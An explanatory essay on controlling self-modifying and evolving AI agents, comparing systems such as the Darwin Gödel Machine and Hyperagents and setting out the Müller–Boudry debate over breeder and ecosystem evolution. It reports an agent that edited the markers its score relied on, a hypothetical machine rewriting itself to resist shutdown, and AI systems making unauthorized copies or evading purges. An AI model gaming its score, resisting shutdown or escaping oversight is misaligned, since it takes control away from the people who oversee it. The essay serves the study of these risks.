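In this table, "person" includes fixed code the experimenter wrote or chose, and "program" means the evolving individual, acting through its code or inherited numbers.

| System | Amount | Form | Inspection | Parents | Score | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies with inherited step sizes | Program | Both | Person | Person | Person | Person |
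| Avida | Mostly person | Both | Person | Competition | Person, through rewards | Person |
| Autoconstruction | Mostly program | Program | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Gödel machine | Program | Program | Program, by proof | Program | Person at first | Person, through the hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Both | Both | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Hyperagents | Program | Program | Person | Person | Person | Person |

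Some entries are simplified. In evolution strategies, the experimenter chooses the normal distribution, but inherited step sizes and angles can stretch and rotate it. In Avida, nobody picks the parents, but the experimenter influences which organisms spread by deciding which tasks to reward.

The Gödel machine has no population, so choosing a parent means deciding whether a new version replaces the old one. Whoever controls the hardware can still switch the machine off. But the machine's usual goal is to maximize total reward over its remaining life, so it could adopt a rewrite that made it harder to switch off if it proved that the extra time would bring more reward.

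In existing systems, the experimenter has mostly given up the first two powers and kept the last three. Avida is the main exception, because competition determines which organisms become parents.

### The fixed parts of Hyperagents

In *Hyperagents*, the meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and the number of calls to the language model, within a time limit for each iteration. It can't change the language model, the tasks, the code that evaluates answers, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The researchers fixed these parts for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. They also ran the agents in containers without general network access and logged every prompt, tool call and code change.

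They point out that every real system has a fixed boundary somewhere, even if it is only the hardware. They would like later versions to move this boundary outward, first to the outer loop and the evaluation and eventually to the hardware.

The parent-selection rule is fixed, but it adjusts to the archive. It uses the formula from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) but replaces the constant midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three best scores so far, which keeps selection strong as scores rise. Suppose the three best agents score 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, a fourth scores 0.50, and none has children. The best agent is less than twice as likely as the fourth to become a parent under the DGM's rule, but almost four times as likely with the moving midpoint.

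### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers made this rule editable too. Selection began at random, and the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents with whatever rule its code contained. These are the median test scores, averaged over paper review and robot reward design, from five runs of each version:

| How the system chose parents | Final score |
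|---|---|
| At random throughout | 0.428 |
| At random at first, then by the agents' own rule | 0.491 |
| By the handwritten rule | 0.532 |

The first agent scored 0.030. None of the differences between the three versions was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that agents can rewrite the rule without ruining the search, but not that doing so improves it.

Within a few iterations, every run had rediscovered a standard method that adds a bonus for agents with few children:

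$$\text{priority}=\text{score}+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

Here n is the agent's number of children, N is the total number of children across the archive, and w sets the size of the bonus. With w = 0.2 and N = 20, an agent that scores 0.9 and has nine children gets a priority of 1.01. An agent that scores 0.7 and has no children gets 1.05, so it goes first. Later rules also rewarded diversity or recency, and some raised the bonus when scores stopped improving. The researchers suspect that this complexity made the evolved rules less reliable than the handwritten one.

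An editable rule could also free a lineage from selection. Suppose an agent's rule always picks the newest agent as the parent. Its child would inherit the rule, become the newest agent and pick itself, and so on, whatever the scores. The evolved rules that *Hyperagents* describes all still used the scores, but the procedure did not require this.

### Variation that selection can't use

If the experimenter chooses the parents and defines the score, an inherited variation operator can waste computing time but can't make the offspring it produces survive. If it ruins 99 of every 100 offspring, the survival rule discards those 99 and may keep the other. The experimenter can't predict what the offspring will look like, but still decides which of them have descendants.

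The experimenter can't steer a lineage through selection when its offspring barely differ. This can happen when inherited mutation rates fall too low, programs evolve to make exact copies of themselves, or genomes become so robust that most mutations have little effect. For example, if 100 offspring are all copies of a OneMax string with 90 ones, keeping the best 20 is no different from keeping any 20.

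The problem is worse when the experimenter wants to remove a trait that the whole population shares. Lowering the carriers' scores doesn't help until a variant without the trait appears. If one offspring in 10,000 lacks it and each generation has 100 offspring, the average wait is about 100 generations. The experimenter can shorten the wait, and regain some control over variation, by adding mutations from outside or returning to an ancestor without the trait. The experimenter can also stop the run, so even a lineage this hard to steer is not out of control.

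### Edits that reach the score

A program can also gain control that the experimenter meant to keep. When the DGM's designers scored agents on false tool reports, agent 114's own code wrote the markers that the score depended on. The table lists a person as controlling the DGM's score, as the designers intended, but for that experiment the entry should have been "both".

To show who controls the score, the experimenter has to list the editable files and also trace everything the score depends on, including logs, output formats and helper programs, to check that the agent can't change any of it. *Hyperagents* keeps the final test problems away from the agents for this reason, but acknowledges that the agents could still exploit weaknesses in the scores used during the search.

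### Changes that outpace review

*Hyperagents* also warns that self-modifying systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them. The DGM was slow enough to follow, at about six new agents a day. Suppose a system makes 100 agents a day and its reviewers can read 20. After ten days, 800 are unread. If one change in 200 is harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one unread agent contains a harmful change, and that agent may already have descendants.

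The experimenter can keep control by requiring a review before any agent becomes a parent, but evolution then goes no faster than the reviewers. The experimenter loses control by deciding to let unreviewed agents reproduce, and the pressure to do so grows as the delay becomes harder to accept. Automated reviewers are faster, but Ofria found in Avida that repeated selection favors whatever an automatic check misses.

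### Reproduction that needs no permission

Digital organisms in Tierra and Avida reproduce without the experimenter choosing the parents. The experimenter can still stop the run, because the organisms depend on a virtual computer that can be paused, inspected or erased.

The experimenter loses several kinds of control at once if programs can copy themselves to computers the experimenter doesn't run. Competition among the copies then determines which become parents, survival replaces the score, and the experimenter has to find every copy to stop the run. The other failures usually remove one kind of control at a time.

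Researchers in evolutionary robotics proposed a safeguard before language-model agents made the question urgent. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) considered physical robots that could reproduce and evolve. Such robots could multiply until they exhausted local resources, or evolve harmful ways of doing their jobs, such as dismantling houses for the stones. They could also dominate people even if selection had not directly favored domination.

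Their main proposal is to confine reproduction to one or a few centers. Each center would 3D-print body parts and assemble them into robots with stored batteries, sensors and processors. The operators could count the robots, limit how many they made per day, and test each one before releasing it. They could also check the digital genome and destroy it before building anything. A "kill switch" would end evolution by shutting the center down.

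Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to adapt to such measures. They consider it very unlikely that the robots would find another way to reproduce, but more realistic that the robots would stop sharing the data people use to monitor them. A mandatory recorder, like an aircraft's black box, would partly solve this. Robots might also evolve lovable features that could make operators reluctant to use the kill switch. Designers could give the first robots safe goals, but would have to verify that each new robot still had them.

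Central control of robots is plausible partly because they need manufactured parts. Software needs only storage, processing power and a way to copy files. The DGM's agents do have one comparable dependence, because they can't work without a language model that another company runs. An agent built on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, doesn't depend on a company in this way.

### Breeders and ecosystems

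*Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, makes a similar demand for central control, but for AI in general. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Viktor Müller, who studies virus evolution, wrote it with the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry.

They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment without human control. In terms of the six powers, a breeder chooses the parents and defines the score, while in an ecosystem nobody does. A program that optimizes prompts is an example of breeding, and Tierra is an ecosystem, though a sealed one.

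Müller and colleagues don't regard breeding as safe either. Their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Breeders of animals and plants have mostly selected traits that don't affect whether people can control reproduction. For example, a cow that gives better milk is no harder to keep in a field. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or evade their controls.

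A second argument concerns attempts to stop reproduction. Unless control is perfect, it favors whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose that repeated purges delete 99% of ordinary copies of a program but only 50% of a rare variant, which makes up one copy in 1,000 at the start. If the survivors multiply equally between purges, the variant's share changes as follows:

| Purges | Share of the evasive variant |
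|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 99% |

The first purge removes nearly all the copies, so it appears to succeed. By the third purge, almost all the remaining copies are of the kind that a purge deletes only half the time.

Müller and colleagues add that a system doesn't need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behavior of mammals without any intelligence. AI could also evolve faster than organisms do, because it can pass on what it has learned and design its own improvements. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another possible shortcut, in which a language model predicts what it needs to replicate, then finds and incorporates suitable code, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other lineages.

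They conclude that the reproduction of AI systems must remain under central human control, and that this control has to be complete.

### The case that AI is still domesticated

The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes how close this danger is. He and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* that natural selection produces selfish creatures only under certain conditions, which AI development doesn't meet. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that in biology, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. By this test, dogs are domesticated, but most house cats are only partly domesticated because they choose their own mates.

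In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry expects selection to produce obedient and helpful AI because companies, regulators and customers prefer it. Müller and colleagues say that techniques like the DGM are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry answers that people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces in the wild.

The DGM's experimenters kept control over the choice of parents, the score and when to stop, which supports Boudry's description of the system as it stands. But Müller and colleagues are describing where such systems are heading. *Hyperagents* went further than the DGM by making the meta agent editable and then, in one experiment, the choice of parents as well.

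Müller and colleagues also object that there is no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and the users, hobbyists and competitors who do so want different things. Some select for engagement or for the ability to attack computers. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, which produced a variety of breeds rather than one dominant type. An AI that criminals breed for attacks may be harmful, but the harm comes from their intentions, not from blind evolution.

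If 1,000 groups each breed their own copies, people still choose every parent, so having many selectors doesn't make the process natural selection. But no one can end the process or inspect all the variants, so people have less control than if someone could be held accountable for it.

Boudry's other main argument is that greater ability does not necessarily make a system harder to control. Chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability and difficulty of control can be independent, but a chess program only chooses moves on a board. Coding agents run commands, edit files and may modify their own successors, so their ability affects the means of controlling them much more directly.

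Boudry thinks that some AI systems will eventually reproduce without supervision, by accident or through malice, and accepts that they could be dangerous. He agrees that trying to eradicate them would select for resistance. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He also expects domesticated AI to help track down feral AI.

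### The rejoinder

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's argument with a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Because some experts consider the collapse of human society possible, they want regulation to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

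In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that this principle counts the risks of a technology but not the benefits lost by restricting it. He cites opposition to nuclear energy, which kept more fossil-fuel plants running and so caused many deaths from air pollution. He allows for a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks, so he objects to the general principle more than to regulation.

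Müller and colleagues also defend their claim that breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, nobody will fully understand how they work inside, so people will have to judge them by their behavior. This makes rare failures easy to miss. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 independent tests, but it would appear about 100 times in a million uses.

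Boudry points out that dog breeders also selected on appearance and behavior for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This shows that such breeding can work, but the harm from a rare failure matters too. A dog that bites hurts a few people before its owner stops breeding from it, whereas a faulty AI may already be running in many places at once.

The two sides also mean different things by deception. For Müller and colleagues, deception gives an AI system leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training, and the system could use that leverage to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry reserves the word for behavior that serves the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. In his view, a language model only imitates deception, since its later propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. If he is right, a model's lies are not evidence of Darwinian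 evolution. They could still mislead the people who decide which model to copy, and then affect its propagation.

The reply's strongest evidence that the danger may be near comes from experiments on copying. Müller and colleagues cite some in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. An ecosystem would also require the copies to differ in heritable ways that affect how well they persist and spread. But these results weaken any argument that relies on AI being unable to reproduce without help.

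### Measurable thresholds

For regulators, the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to use unless someone can measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an AI system, including the software around the model, has five properties. The DGM shows how the check might work:

| Property | In the DGM |
|---|---|
| It can create new copies or instances on its own | No, the outer loop creates them |
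| Changes persist from one version to the next | Yes, in the agent's code |
| It has a way of producing variation | Yes, agents edit their code |
| Something selects among the variants | Yes, benchmark scores |
| It can act on an outside environment | Only within an isolated one |

The answers for Promptbreeder would be much the same, since it too has inheritance, variation and selection. Those three properties are common in ordinary research, so independent copying and access to an outside environment are the main signs of a dangerous system.

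Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, model changes and reward models. Developers would also have to meet fixed requirements before release. Agents couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would need a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

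These conditions are more specific than a demand for central control, and an auditor could check most of them. But they are mostly yes-or-no rules, and the proposal doesn't specify how much evolvability should trigger them. Revoking a signature also wouldn't stop a copy on a machine whose owner ignores signature checks.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides consider uncontrolled evolution dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree about whether people who keep choosing the most capable AI systems will gradually lose control of them.

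Biologists have a way to express this question. If selection acts directly on only one trait, the average change in a second trait per generation is approximately

$$\Delta z_2=G_{12}\,\beta_1$$

where β₁ is the strength of selection on the first trait and G₁₂ measures how far the two traits vary together because of inheritance. Let the first trait be capability and the second controllability. If G₁₂ is zero, as Boudry's chess example suggests, breeders can increase capability without affecting control. If it is negative, as Müller and colleagues fear, control declines each generation even though nobody selects against it.

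*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly such a linked trait can change. The experiment used populations of 20 language-model agents that differed only in their prompts. The agents answered multiplication and subtraction problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (piece of text) the agent wrote cost one unit.

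When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a mutated copy of one of the five most profitable prompts. A language model made the mutations by rewriting the prompt. In a third version, the program removed and copied agents at random. These are the averages of ten runs, from the first round to the last:

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
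| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Charging for tokens sharply reduced accuracy, although the market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy itself. Agents that wrote less showed less of their working and made more mistakes, and the correlation between accuracy and tokens across all 1,751 agents was 0.82. The agents never learned the payment rule or received any feedback, so they couldn't have planned this. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

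Without selection, accuracy seemed to rise, perhaps because the rewriting model tended to make prompts more elaborate, but the rise was not statistically significant. If the rise was real, selection for short answers overcame an opposing bias.

Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as an example of AI evolving in undesirable ways. Boudry could fairly call it breeding, since the researchers set the prices, removed the bankrupt agents and decided how to copy the successful ones. Both descriptions fit, because people can control the score and the choice of parents and still lose a trait they left out of the score. But the researchers picked two traits they already knew to be linked, so we can't tell from the result whether capability and controllability are linked in the same way.

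A similar experiment could measure that. Researchers would breed agents for capability over many generations while people controlled everything except variation. Separate tests in each generation would check whether the agents obeyed commands to stop, stayed within their permissions and reported their actions honestly. The results could not affect selection, or the agents might evolve to pass the tests. A second line with random selection would show how much of any change came from mutation alone. If capability rose while control held steady across several kinds of agents, Boudry's account of domestication would be much stronger. If control fell, Müller and colleagues would have evidence that breeding itself is unsafe. The *Hyperagents* researchers have released their agents and logs, so part of this work could begin with existing lineages.

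To judge how near an ecosystem is, we would need evidence from computers outside the laboratory that copies of an agent persist where nobody has chosen to run them, that they pass on their differences when copied, and that some versions spread at the expense of others.
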